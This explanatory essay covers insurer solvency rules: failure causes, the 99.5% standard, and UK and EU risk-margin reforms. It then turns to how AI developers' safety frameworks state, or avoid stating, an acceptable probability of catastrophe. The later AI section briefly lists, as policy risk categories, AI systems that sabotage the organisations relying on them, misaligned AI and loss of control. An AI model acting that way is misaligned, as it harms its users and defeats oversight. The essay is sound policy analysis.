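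The most expensive rescue was that of American International Group (AIG), for which the US government put together a package of up to $150 billion, equal to 15% to 20% of the group's assets by EIOPA's estimate. AIG had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. *Solvency Regulation of Insurance Companies* (Wang, 2021) explains that these swaps connected AIG closely with banks. AIG's models left out the risk that mattered, which was that its trading partners would demand collateral. A probability of insolvency from those models could have been too low even if they were correct about every risk they covered.

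Whether AIG counts as a failure also depends on the definition. A company that needs public money has failed under EIOPA's definition, but a government bailout is not an impairment under AM Best's current one, because no court puts the company into rehabilitation or liquidation.

### What makes insurers fail?

The Sharma report, which the European Commission published in 2002, looked at why insurers get into trouble. According to EIOPA's summary, it found that failures rarely have a single cause. They usually start with poor management or another internal problem, which leads to bad decisions about risk. Those decisions leave the company exposed when something goes wrong outside it, such as a market fall.

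EIOPA added fraud to the Sharma report's list of risks and asked supervisors to rank up to five causes for each case. Across all the answers, incompetent managers or staff and weak governance came up most often. Among failures, the most common main cause was incompetence, followed by technical provisions that were too low, weak governance, bad investment decisions and fraud. Fraud was never the main cause of a near miss, perhaps because supervisors discover it too late to save the insurer.

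The next table sorts EIOPA's main causes into two groups, for failures and near misses together.

| Main cause | Insurers with assets of €100 million or more | Smaller insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, pricing, investments, markets and credit | 49% | 41% |
| Management, governance, accounting, fraud, owners and other business problems | 49% | 57% |

The SCR is meant to cover the first group. It covers little of the second, apart from some fraud that counts as operational risk. Suppose the managers of the invented insurer have inflated its assets from 100 to 130. Its reported own funds are 30 against an SCR of 25.8, so it appears to pass, but its real own funds are zero. If a stricter confidence level raised the SCR above 30, the managers could still appear to pass by inflating the assets further.

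Weak reserves are a harder case, because reserves set too low from the start inflate the insurer's own funds and may also lower its SCR. Reserves come up in nearly every study. An IAIS analysis cited by EIOPA attributes 45% of property and casualty impairments between 1969 and 2014 to deficient reserves and inadequate pricing. AM Best attributed eight of the nine American impairments it had counted for 2013 to the same combination, according to Carrier Management.

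EIOPA's figure for reserves is much lower, at 15% of cases. EIOPA suggests the difference is partly because its method follows the Sharma report, which treats weak reserves as the result of an earlier cause, and partly because the IAIS looked only at property and casualty insurers. Both figures could be right, since an insurer can fail because of both its reserves and its managers, for example when reckless managers set prices too low and then refuse to admit it.

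In its latest figures, AM Best named a specific cause for only 115 of the 433 property and casualty impairments from 2000 to 2024. Catastrophe losses caused 39 of those and fraud or alleged fraud 25. A hurricane is easier to identify as a cause than ten years of slightly low prices, so catastrophes may make up a smaller share of the other 318. Still, they caused 13 impairments in 2021 and 2022, all of Florida or Louisiana insurers hit by hurricanes, and nine since then, eight of which involved severe storms, mostly in the Midwest. European supervisors hardly ever named a catastrophe as a cause.

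### Once in eight million years

In the standard normal model, the SCR is 2.58 standard deviations of an insurer's yearly result, so twice the SCR is 5.15. The probability that the result falls at least that far below its mean in a given year is about 0.000013%, or once in roughly eight million years. If all 3,900 European insurers held twice their SCR, about one would fail every 2,000 years.

There is no good reason to believe this, because an insurer's records are too short to show which shape of tail is right. The table compares the normal curve with three Pareto distributions, and all four have a one-in-200 chance of a loss above the SCR.

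| Assumed tail | Own funds equal to the SCR | 1.5 times the SCR | Twice the SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 200 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| Pareto with $a = 4$ | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Pareto with $a = 3$ | 1 in 200 | 1 in 675 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Pareto with $a = 2$ | 1 in 200 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 800 |

The default probabilities in the European Commission's detailed rules also fall far more slowly than the normal curve as an insurer's capital rises. If they kept falling as they do between 100% and 122% of the SCR, an insurer with 200% would have about a one in 2,600 chance of default.

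Even if the normal curve were right, mistakes in the standard deviation would matter much more this far into the tail. If the true standard deviation is 20% higher than the insurer thinks, a one-in-200 chance roughly triples, but a supposed one-in-eight-million chance becomes about one in 110,000, nearly 70 times as likely.

Causes outside the model matter more than either of these. If about 0.2% of European insurers fail each year, and about half of those failures start with management, governance or fraud, then these causes ruin about one insurer in 1,000 each year. That is almost 8,000 times the modelled risk of an insurer with twice its SCR. Such an insurer can absorb more of its managers' mistakes than a weaker one, so its risk from these causes is probably lower than one in 1,000, but there is no reason to think it is thousands of times lower.

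If an insurer raises its own funds from 1.5 times its SCR to twice its SCR, its probability of failure falls by a factor of more than 400 under the normal model, but by a factor of only 2.4 under the Pareto distribution with $a = 3$. If its managers are falsifying the accounts, it may be no safer.

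## What happens when a government wants to change the figure?

Insurers fail too rarely for anyone to check the 0.5% figure against experience, so governments have a lot of freedom to change the rules behind it. After the UK left the EU, the British government kept the 0.5% figure but changed how insurers value their obligations. The Bank of England estimated that this change would raise a life insurer's yearly chance of failure from 0.5% to 0.6%.

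The argument was about two items on the balance sheet, the risk margin and the matching adjustment. Both the government and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) wanted to cut the risk margin. The PRA wanted to tighten the matching adjustment, but the government refused.

### The risk margin

The British formula for the risk margin, the amount that makes another company willing to take over an insurer's policies, is

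$$RM = c \sum_{t \ge 0} \max(\lambda^t,\, 0.25)\, \frac{SCR(t)}{(1+r_{t+1})^{t+1}}$$

where $SCR(t)$ is the capital that the new owner would need after $t$ years, $r_{t+1}$ is the risk-free interest rate for that period and $c$ is the yearly cost of holding the capital. The factor $\lambda$ shrinks the later years. Under the inherited EU rules $c$ was 6% and there was no shrinking, so $\lambda$ was in effect 1.

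Suppose the new owner of a block of pensions would need capital of 10 today, falling evenly to zero over 40 years. The EU formula gives a risk margin of 8.4 at an interest rate of 3%, and 10.7 at 1%, because distant years count for more when rates are low. Insurers disliked this sensitivity. Life insurers' risk margins fell from more than £32 billion at the end of 2021 to £22 billion six months later, after interest rates had risen.

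The new British rules lower the rate $c$ to 4% and, for long-term business, set the shrinking factor $\lambda$ at 0.9. These changes cut the margin needed for the pensions block from 8.4 to 2.8. About half of the cut comes from each.

### The matching adjustment

Insurers that sell annuities, which are pensions paid until death, back them with bonds and loans held for decades. These assets yield more than risk-free ones, partly to compensate investors for the risk that borrowers default and partly to compensate them for tying up their money. An insurer that never needs to sell can safely keep the second part, so the rules let it count that income as capital immediately by discounting its obligations at a higher rate. The addition to the rate is called the matching adjustment, and the part of the yield that the insurer must exclude as compensation for risk is called the fundamental spread.

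The PRA's chief executive, Sam Woods, gave an example of two bonds with the same credit rating, one yielding 2% and the other 5%. The risk-free rate is 1%. The fundamental spread depends on the rating, so the rules set it at 0.5% for both bonds. The matching adjustment is therefore 0.5% for the first bond and 3.5% for the second.

To see the effect on a balance sheet, suppose an insurer receives 80 today and promises to pay 100 in 20 years. It buys enough of one of the bonds to produce exactly 100 when the payment is due and keeps the rest in cash.

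| | Bond yielding 2% | Bond yielding 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the bond | 67.3 | 37.7 |
| Cash left over | 12.7 | 42.3 |
| Rate for discounting the promise | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Recorded value of the promise | 74.2 | 41.5 |
| Own funds, before any risk margin | 5.8 | 38.5 |

Without a matching adjustment, the promise would be worth 82.0 and the insurer would be insolvent on paper. With the 5% bond, the adjustment is worth 40.5, which is more than the bond cost. In *Solvency II*, a speech on the reforms, Woods (2022) said this was true of a group of assets that British insurers held.

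If one more percentage point of the 5% is really payment for risk, the promise should be recorded at 50.3, and the insurer's own funds fall to 29.7. The SCR doesn't protect policyholders from this error, because it tests whether own funds are large enough, and the error is in how own funds are measured. Woods made the same point when he warned against confusing capital requirements with capital resources. He added that a one-year test makes sense for 30-year promises only if the starting valuation allows for the long-term risks.

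He had three complaints about the fundamental spread. Regulators base it on past defaults and allow too little for the future being worse. Those defaults were on corporate and government bonds, while insurers are moving into assets such as property loans. And when an asset's market price falls, the rules treat the fall as almost no evidence about future defaults. He said that academics disagree widely about how much of a yield is free of risk, but that the matching adjustment was at the generous end of their range or well outside it.

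Insurers held about £380 billion of assets in matching portfolios, and the adjustment accounted for about £80 billion of the £112 billion in total life insurance capital. If a little over a sixth of that £80 billion turned out to be payment for risk, insurers would have £14 billion less capital than they reported.

### From 0.5% to 0.6%

HM Treasury's *Review of Solvency II*, published in November 2022, announced that the ministry would cut the risk margin by about 65% for long-term life insurance and 30% for general insurance, and leave the level of the fundamental spread unchanged.

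On 16 January 2023 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked Woods how much riskier this made insurers. He said the increase was material but not huge, and that it would be unwise to put a precise number on it (transcript in Treasury Committee, *Bank of England Financial Stability Reports*, 2023). The MPs pressed for a number anyway. Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, replied in a letter dated 22 February, which the committee published on 6 March (*Correspondence from the Governor of the Bank of England*, 2023).

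*Government not as worried about increased risk of insurer collapse* (Simons, 2023) quotes the main passages. Bailey expected life insurers' risk margin to fall from £22 billion to about £8 billion by 2032, when some transitional relief runs out. The £14 billion released was 14% of their own funds. He estimated that this could raise the yearly probability of failure by about 0.1 percentage points, which would cut the chance of an insurer that just met the minimum standard surviving the year from 99.5% to 99.4%. The PRA's preferred package would have released less than half as much capital and raised the probability of failure by less than half as much.

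Woods explained the method to the committee the day after the letter appeared. His staff had averaged two estimates, one from an options-pricing model and one from credit ratings. (An options-pricing model treats a company's shares as an option that pays out only if its assets end up worth more than its debts, and calculates the chance that they won't.) He told MPs that the probability could "only be very broadly estimated" (Treasury Committee, *The work of the Prudential Regulation Authority*, 2023).

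A cruder calculation gives a larger increase. The invented insurer from the first section has a best estimate of 95, a risk margin of 5 and an SCR of 25.8, so it must hold assets of at least 125.8. Cutting the risk margin by 65% lowers that minimum to 122.55. The effect on policyholders' risk depends on how much another company would actually charge to take over the policies.

| What a new owner would charge above the best estimate | Chance of falling short in a year, old rules | New rules |
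|---|---|---|
| 5, as the old formula assumed | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 1.75, as the new formula assumes | 0.18% | 0.5% |

The reform makes the insurer less safe in both rows, but in the second row the insurer started out safer than the law intended, and the reform brings it down to the standard. The government's position was close to the second row, since it thought the old margin overstated what insurers owed. Bailey's estimate started from 0.5%, which is closer to the first row, although his staff found a much smaller increase than a normal curve gives. I would trust the direction of the 0.1-point change but put little trust in its size.

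The committee and the Bank could describe a change from 0.5% to 0.6% as small or large. It means a fifth more failures, or one extra failure a year for every 1,000 insurers holding only the minimum capital. For someone who depends on such an insurer for 30 years, the chance of at least one failure rises from 14.0% to 16.5% under the compounding formula. By the previous section's test, distinguishing the two rates would take about 33,000 firm-years of data.

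Woods told the MPs, who were focusing on the move from 99.5% to 99.4%, that the matching adjustment mattered more to him. The Bank's letter gave no probability for that adjustment.

### The case for going ahead

The Treasury received 67 responses to its consultation. Almost all respondents thought the risk margin was much larger than it needed to be, and they broadly agreed that a 60% to 70% cut would not materially weaken protection. The PRA also wanted a large cut, so this part was fairly uncontroversial.

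Insurers opposed the change to the fundamental spread. Many said that the existing spread already allowed for about 2.5 times the historical rate of defaults. They argued that a bond's extra yield reflects investor sentiment as well as the risk of default, and that an insurer holding the bond to maturity can ignore changes in sentiment. If the fundamental spread followed market yields, they said, their recorded capital would fluctuate, and they would have to hold more of it, charge more for annuities and invest less in assets such as infrastructure. Some added that the instability could endanger otherwise sound companies.

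The actuaries' professional body, IFoA (2022), shared insurers' worry about volatility, and the accountants' body warned in ICAEW's *Review of Solvency II* (2022) that a tighter spread would make balance sheets less stable. Volatility is a good argument against one way of calculating the fundamental spread, but a weaker one for leaving the level where it is, because a regulator could add a fixed allowance that doesn't move with the market. The PRA had already replaced its first design with one that it judged about 70% less volatile.

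The government also wanted investment, and expected the whole package to let insurers put tens of billions of pounds into long-term assets. But the PRA claimed that its own version would release 10% to 15% of life insurers' capital at the low interest rates of 2020 and 2021, enough to support £45 billion to £90 billion of investment. If rates rose, it would release 5% to 7%. The choice was therefore between a smaller release and a larger one. City AM's *Sniffy frustrations at Solvency II reforms betray Bank’s out-of-touch approach* argued for the larger one, on the grounds that the Bank would have halved the benefit to avoid a minimal risk.

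However, the government decided not to restrict what insurers did with the released capital, so they didn't have to invest it. The Treasury had asked how it could be sure that insurers wouldn't hand the money to shareholders, and several respondents answered that competition would push insurers to cut prices instead. Woods said nobody could conclusively prove whether a tighter matching adjustment would have reduced investment.

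Lawyers at Slaughter and May, in *Solvency UK*, attributed the government's decision to "significant pushback and lobbying from insurers". The PRA later faced claims that insurers had captured it. City AM's *PRA hits back at claims it has been 'captured' by insurance sector* reports that Woods denied this to MPs, and offered as evidence that the committee's chair had once asked whether he would resign over the reforms.

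### What became law

The new risk margin took effect on 31 December 2023. HM Treasury told Parliament in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Insurance and Reinsurance Undertakings (Prudential Requirements) (Risk Margin)* (2023) that the change should not materially affect policyholders' protection, because insurers would still have to hold enough capital for a one-in-200-year shock. The memorandum did not mention the Bank's 0.6%. It put the immediate release at £9.2 billion for the whole industry, using interest rates from June 2023. Bailey's £14 billion covered only life insurers, used interest rates from a year earlier, and measured the release after the transitional relief had ended.

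The ministry also reported that the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's impact assessments, had rated this one "not fit for purpose". The committee found too little evidence for the direct costs to business and rated the rest of the assessment good or satisfactory. The Treasury went ahead because it had promised to finish by the end of the year.

That first change was temporary because it amended EU law that Britain was about to repeal. The PRA published its permanent rules in November 2024, according to Hogan Lovells' *Solvency II Divergence Hub*. The formula's numbers are set in legislation, *The Insurance and Reinsurance Undertakings (Prudential Requirements) Regulations 2023*, so the PRA can't raise the 4% on its own. The Treasury said it kept parts of the regime in legislation to give insurers certainty.

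The government refused the reform but gave the PRA other powers. A named senior manager at each insurer using the matching adjustment must attest that the fundamental spread covers all the risks the insurer keeps. An insurer that thinks the standard allowance is too low can add to it. The PRA can run stress tests and publish the results for individual companies. The government also made the spread vary within each rating, so that AA+ and AA- bonds no longer get the same allowance.

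These powers depend heavily on insurers volunteering unfavourable information about themselves. A manager who adds to the standard allowance loses business to competitors who don't, and Woods had already described companies being forced towards assets with large matching adjustments to win pension schemes. He also promised MPs that the PRA would not use the new powers to recreate the reform the government had rejected.

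In 2022 the government promised to review the fundamental spread in five years, after the PRA had published its own evaluation. In late 2026 that review is still about a year away.

### The EU's turn

EU lawmakers have also left 99.5% alone and changed the valuation rules around it. The amended directive, which applies from 30 January 2027, lowers the risk margin's yearly cost of capital from 6% to 4.75% and adds a factor that shrinks in later years. The Commission adopted the detailed rules in October 2025. EIOPA had advised more caution in 2020, recommending that the EU keep the 6% and use a factor of 0.975 that never fell below one half. Insurance Europe, the industry's federation, pressed for larger cuts.

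Here is what each version would mean for the block of pensions described above, at an interest rate of 3%.

| Rule | Risk margin | Change from the original rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original Solvency II: 6% and no shrinking | 8.4 | None |
| EIOPA's 2020 advice: 6%, factor 0.975, floor 0.5 | 6.6 | −21% |
| New EU rate of 4.75%, combined with EIOPA's factor | 5.3 | −38% |
| British rules: 4%, factor 0.9, floor 0.25 | 2.8 | −67% |

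The third row is only an illustration, because it uses the factor from EIOPA's advice rather than the one in the Commission's final rules. On those figures, insurers in Paris and London would both report that they meet a 99.5% standard on the same pensions, but the London company would hold 2.5 less in assets.

Woods noted in 2022 that the EU was tightening another rule, which covers how insurers discount payments due so far ahead that the market offers no reliable interest rate. The rule affected obligations in euros but not those in pounds. A payment of 100 due in 40 years is worth 30.7 today at 3% and 33.8 at 2.75%, so cutting the rate by a quarter of a point adds a tenth to the obligation. Woods also thought the Commission's proposals at that stage would release much less capital than the British ones, relative to the size of the market.

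### Who decides, and who answers for it?

The two systems divide the work in similar ways.

| Task | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rate in the risk margin | HM Treasury, in regulations that Parliament can reject | European Parliament and Council, in the directive |
| Advise on the risk | PRA | EIOPA |
| Write detailed rules | PRA | European Commission |
| Calculate each insurer's capital | The insurer | The insurer |
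| Check the calculation | PRA | National supervisors |

Bailey told MPs that where to draw the line is "subjective; you can't draw an objective line". Julia Black, an external member of the PRA's governing committee, agreed that the PRA didn't consider the reformed rules safe enough. But she called the trade-off a judgement for Parliament and the government, and said the PRA would implement whatever they decided. The PRA's main legal duty is to protect policyholders, while ministers also want growth, so it isn't surprising that they chose differently from the same evidence.

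I think this is the right division of labour, but it works only if the people deciding see the estimate. The PRA supplied a number because MPs insisted on one. By then the government had announced its decision, and the ministry later told Parliament that protection would be materially unchanged. The regulations also went through the negative procedure, under which they become law without a vote unless either House of Parliament rejects them.

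The PRA must now report to Parliament on whether its new powers keep risk within its tolerance, so MPs can regularly return to the question. But insurers produce most of the figures the PRA relies on, including their own ratings of assets that no agency has rated.

If the judgement proves wrong, the compensation scheme pays first, and the surviving insurers would probably cover at least part of the cost through higher levies, as Bailey explained in a passage quoted in Insurance Business' *Insurer failure more likely under revised capital rules, warns BoE*. Woods thought it highly likely that a shortfall in the capital behind pensions would fall on public funds. The Treasury therefore has a reason to care about rare failures, though the cost would probably reach a later government than the one that announced the investment.

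## Has anyone stated an acceptable probability of AI catastrophe?

British MPs could press the Bank of England on a move from 99.5% to 99.4% because the law already contained a figure, but AI developers haven't given a comparable one. By December 2025, twelve of them had published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company decides whether a model is too dangerous to build or release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the twelve expressed the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published new documents, but their rules for accepting risk still contain no probability.

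Instead of an acceptable probability, some companies give a severity, such as a number of deaths. Most describe capability thresholds, and nearly all use words such as "acceptable" or "severe".

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the general form as a rule that the chance of criminals using an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, that triggers extra safety measures. Some rules also use training computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may pose systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues would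 use computation only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

The same capability can produce very different risks. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt some kind of attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. A new AI model would raise that chance to 0.5% for any group that can use it. These figures are invented.

| Situation | Chance of at least one successful attack in a year | Increase due to the model |
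|---|---|---|
| 20 groups, no model | 2.0% | None |
| 20 groups, all using the model | 9.5% | 7.6 points |
| 20 groups, safeguards keep 18 from using it | 2.8% | 0.8 points |
| Only 2 groups, both using it | 1.0% | 0.8 points |

A test of the model's abilities would give the same result in the last three rows. A risk threshold of one percentage point would rule out only the release with 20 groups and no safeguards.

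Koessler and colleagues want companies to use the risk threshold to set the capability threshold. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm, and finds the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. In the example, a limit of one percentage point means that a model without safeguards may raise a group's chance of success from 0.1% to no more than about 0.15%. With safeguards that stop 18 of the 20 groups, the limit rises to about 0.6%. American nuclear regulators already use safety goals in a similar way, to decide which protective measures power plants need.

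The calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If there were 100 groups, an unprotected model at the 0.15% threshold would add about 4.5 points of risk instead of one. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds and treat the risk estimate as one consideration in setting those thresholds.

Koessler and colleagues still see several advantages in writing down a risk threshold. It puts the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, so a company can avoid being strict about one and lax about the other. A company that sets its limit in advance will also find it harder to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. And because the limit applies to the outcome, companies can look for cheaper or better ways to meet it. Koessler and colleagues think companies often consider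 whether a capability could cause a disaster but not how likely that is. They warn that this can make capability thresholds too strict, though in the example the thresholds would be too lax if there were more attackers than expected.

### What the companies have written

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved away from a fixed standard. Its original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" but didn't specify them.

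The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It has four capability thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and automated research. Some contain numbers. Anthropic would consider the research threshold met if, for example, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, for example that their users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't put a number on "significantly".

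Anthropic decides case by case whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and it explains its judgment in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The company can therefore accept a higher probability of catastrophe for a more useful model, and outsiders can't know in advance how much higher.

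OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, among other dangers, and OpenAI (2026) calls it the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, it defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. One probability could hardly suit both definitions, because their dollar thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100.

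OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it doesn't say what probability is acceptable. It compares each model with a series of capability tiers. In the highest cyber tier, for instance, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

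OpenAI had to apply a threshold like this in August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's policy is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. This is cautious, but it still requires deciding how unlikely a crossing must be before it counts as ruled out. A company that wants to be 99% sure a model hasn't crossed the threshold will treat it as having crossed much earlier than one that is satisfied with 80%.

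Stelling and colleagues describe the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in 2025. Google DeepMind said its capability thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but did not define "heightened risk" or "severe harm". It declined to set criteria for accepting the risk of misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory. Meta listed specific outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI specified a clear level of severity for harm from misuse but removed the capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft.

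| Company | Probability it accepts | Severity | Capability thresholds | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | COVID-19 or worse for new weapons, otherwise in words | Yes | Benefits must justify the risks |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | None | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Yes | "Acceptable levels" |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | None | Undefined "severe harm" | Yes | No criteria for misalignment |
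| Meta, 2025 | None | A list of outcomes | Yes | Reduce risk to "moderate levels" |
| xAI, 2025 | None | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | Removed from the final version | May shut down if risks are "material and unjustifiable" |

A severity threshold doesn't limit risk unless it comes with a maximum acceptable probability. A company that defines catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, but states no such probability, could accept a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-billion chance of it without contradicting what it published.

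### What governments ask for

Governments have mostly let companies decide how much risk is tolerable. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds using estimates of risk, model capabilities, safeguards or other factors, and most chose capabilities.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a probability. Koessler and colleagues note that measures for managing systemic risk must take account of its severity and probability. The Act also requires the remaining risk from high-risk AI systems, a separate category, to be "acceptable", but these provisions give no figure.

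Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to send a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. A model framework by METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI systems, draws mainly on the code's safety chapter and includes a step called "risk acceptance determination". The company has to decide whether the risk is acceptable but seems to have a lot of freedom in choosing the criteria. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as its public summary for the code, and decides what to accept by reviewing capability tiers, safeguards and safety margins. It evidently considers this enough without publishing a probability.

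California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may discourage companies from being precise, because it would be much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable" than a promise to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 0.01%. A regulator could remove this disincentive by setting the figure itself, as EU lawmakers did for insurers.

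### How the frameworks score

Stelling and her colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework got a mark on each criterion, from 0% (the company doesn't mention it) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher marked the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risk, another marked those on governance, and two more reviewed the results. The team averaged the marks, giving more weight to the criteria they thought most important.

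Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. No company did well on defining a risk tolerance.

| Company | Overall score | Analysing and evaluating risk | Defining a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
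| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |

The last column combines several criteria. Eight of the twelve companies got at least 25% for describing in words what they want to prevent, and Meta got 75%. The highest mark for combining severity with probability was 10%, which went to Meta, OpenAI and a smaller company, Magic. Meta got it for hoping to quantify risks and benefits in future, and the other two for partly quantifying severe harm. Almost every company got zero for seeking outside guidance on its tolerance.

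These marks measure what companies wrote, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. The criteria also reward stating a tolerance whether or not it is sensible. A developer that said it would accept a 5% yearly chance of killing a million people would score better on this point than one that said nothing, although its policy would be appalling. SaferAI also based the standard partly on its own work, since one of the evaluators, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the proposal that supplied the criteria. SaferAI had also helped write one of the frameworks it assessed, that of the Emirati company G42.

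The scores do not cover Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. The new version would probably score higher for explaining how the company weighs risks against benefits, but it would still score poorly on probability.

### Compared with what?

Developers increasingly judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. This makes sense for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, because attacks that would have happened anyway shouldn't count against a model. Koessler and colleagues recommend this approach for such dangers, as long as companies measure the increase in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

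The difficulty is choosing a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies variously compare a new model with what a human expert could do, the world at an earlier date, their own last model or a competitor's. It warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk keeps rising but no single comparison shows it.

Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and each model adds 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each company compares its new model with a world that already contains all the previous ones, and considers an increase of 0.05 points acceptable. After a year, all 20 releases have passed and the chance has risen by one percentage point. If the companies had used a fixed baseline, such as the world before any of these models, they would have measured a total increase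 of 0.1 points by the second release.

European transport regulators use a safer kind of comparison. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one, so risk can only stay level or fall from one system to the next. If AI developers let each model be slightly riskier than the last, the increases add up.

Competitors' models are the most worrying baseline, because one company's recklessness then lowers the standard for the others. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards in a comparable situation, on the grounds that it would add little to the risk.

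Anthropic now gives a fuller defence, arguing that if a careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore promises to delay for safety reasons only in limited circumstances, such as when it clearly leads the field, though it says it might pause in others. When it thinks the industry's overall risk is high and relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps govern the company) must now approve. It must also publish how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors.

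Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a company that can't control its rivals, but it doesn't make the total risk acceptable. If all five companies in the example reason this way, each can be right that its own pause would achieve little, and the risk still rises by a point a year. Only someone with authority over all five can limit the total. Anthropic says the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

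### Numbers from other industries

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already accept some risk without saying so. They give the example of a company that releases a model and might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone obtains a biological weapon. They don't suggest that 0.01% is the right limit.

An acceptable probability of catastrophe is different from a forecast. A researcher who estimates that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe may believe that even 0.001% would be too much. Similarly, a one-in-200 limit for insurers is different from the share of insurers that fail.

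Regulators in other industries have set many numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a plant's yearly risk of killing any given member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those levels, operators usually have to reduce risks until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

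Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. As a result, many accept a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death per person. They agree much less about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million, which a British body used for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, which a Swiss office used for fixed installations and tunnels. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so an AI regulator could find a precedent for almost any figure it chose.

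The limit for individuals would be a particularly bad one to copy. If AI gave each of the world's roughly eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, about 8,000 people would die in an average year. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of AI killing everyone gives each person the same risk. Most people would consider human extinction much worse than 8,000 separate deaths a year, so a limit for AI catastrophe would have to apply to the probability of the whole event.

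A limit's scope matters as much as its number. American rocket regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers during a launch, then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same overall. Aviation's limit applies to each hour of flight, so a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at the limit would average one such failure every 20 years. An AI limit for each model would likewise allow more total risk as companies released more models. Limiting the risk over 12 months would be convenient for companies, but Koessler and colleagues note that someone might need several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help.

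Some regulators have instead set an acceptable level of risk by looking at the risks people take voluntarily, such as driving. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while people harmed by an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. The maritime industry used aviation as a guide to work out how much economic benefit should justify each expected death. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this method would transfer easily to AI, because company revenues don't capture benefits such as scientific discoveries.

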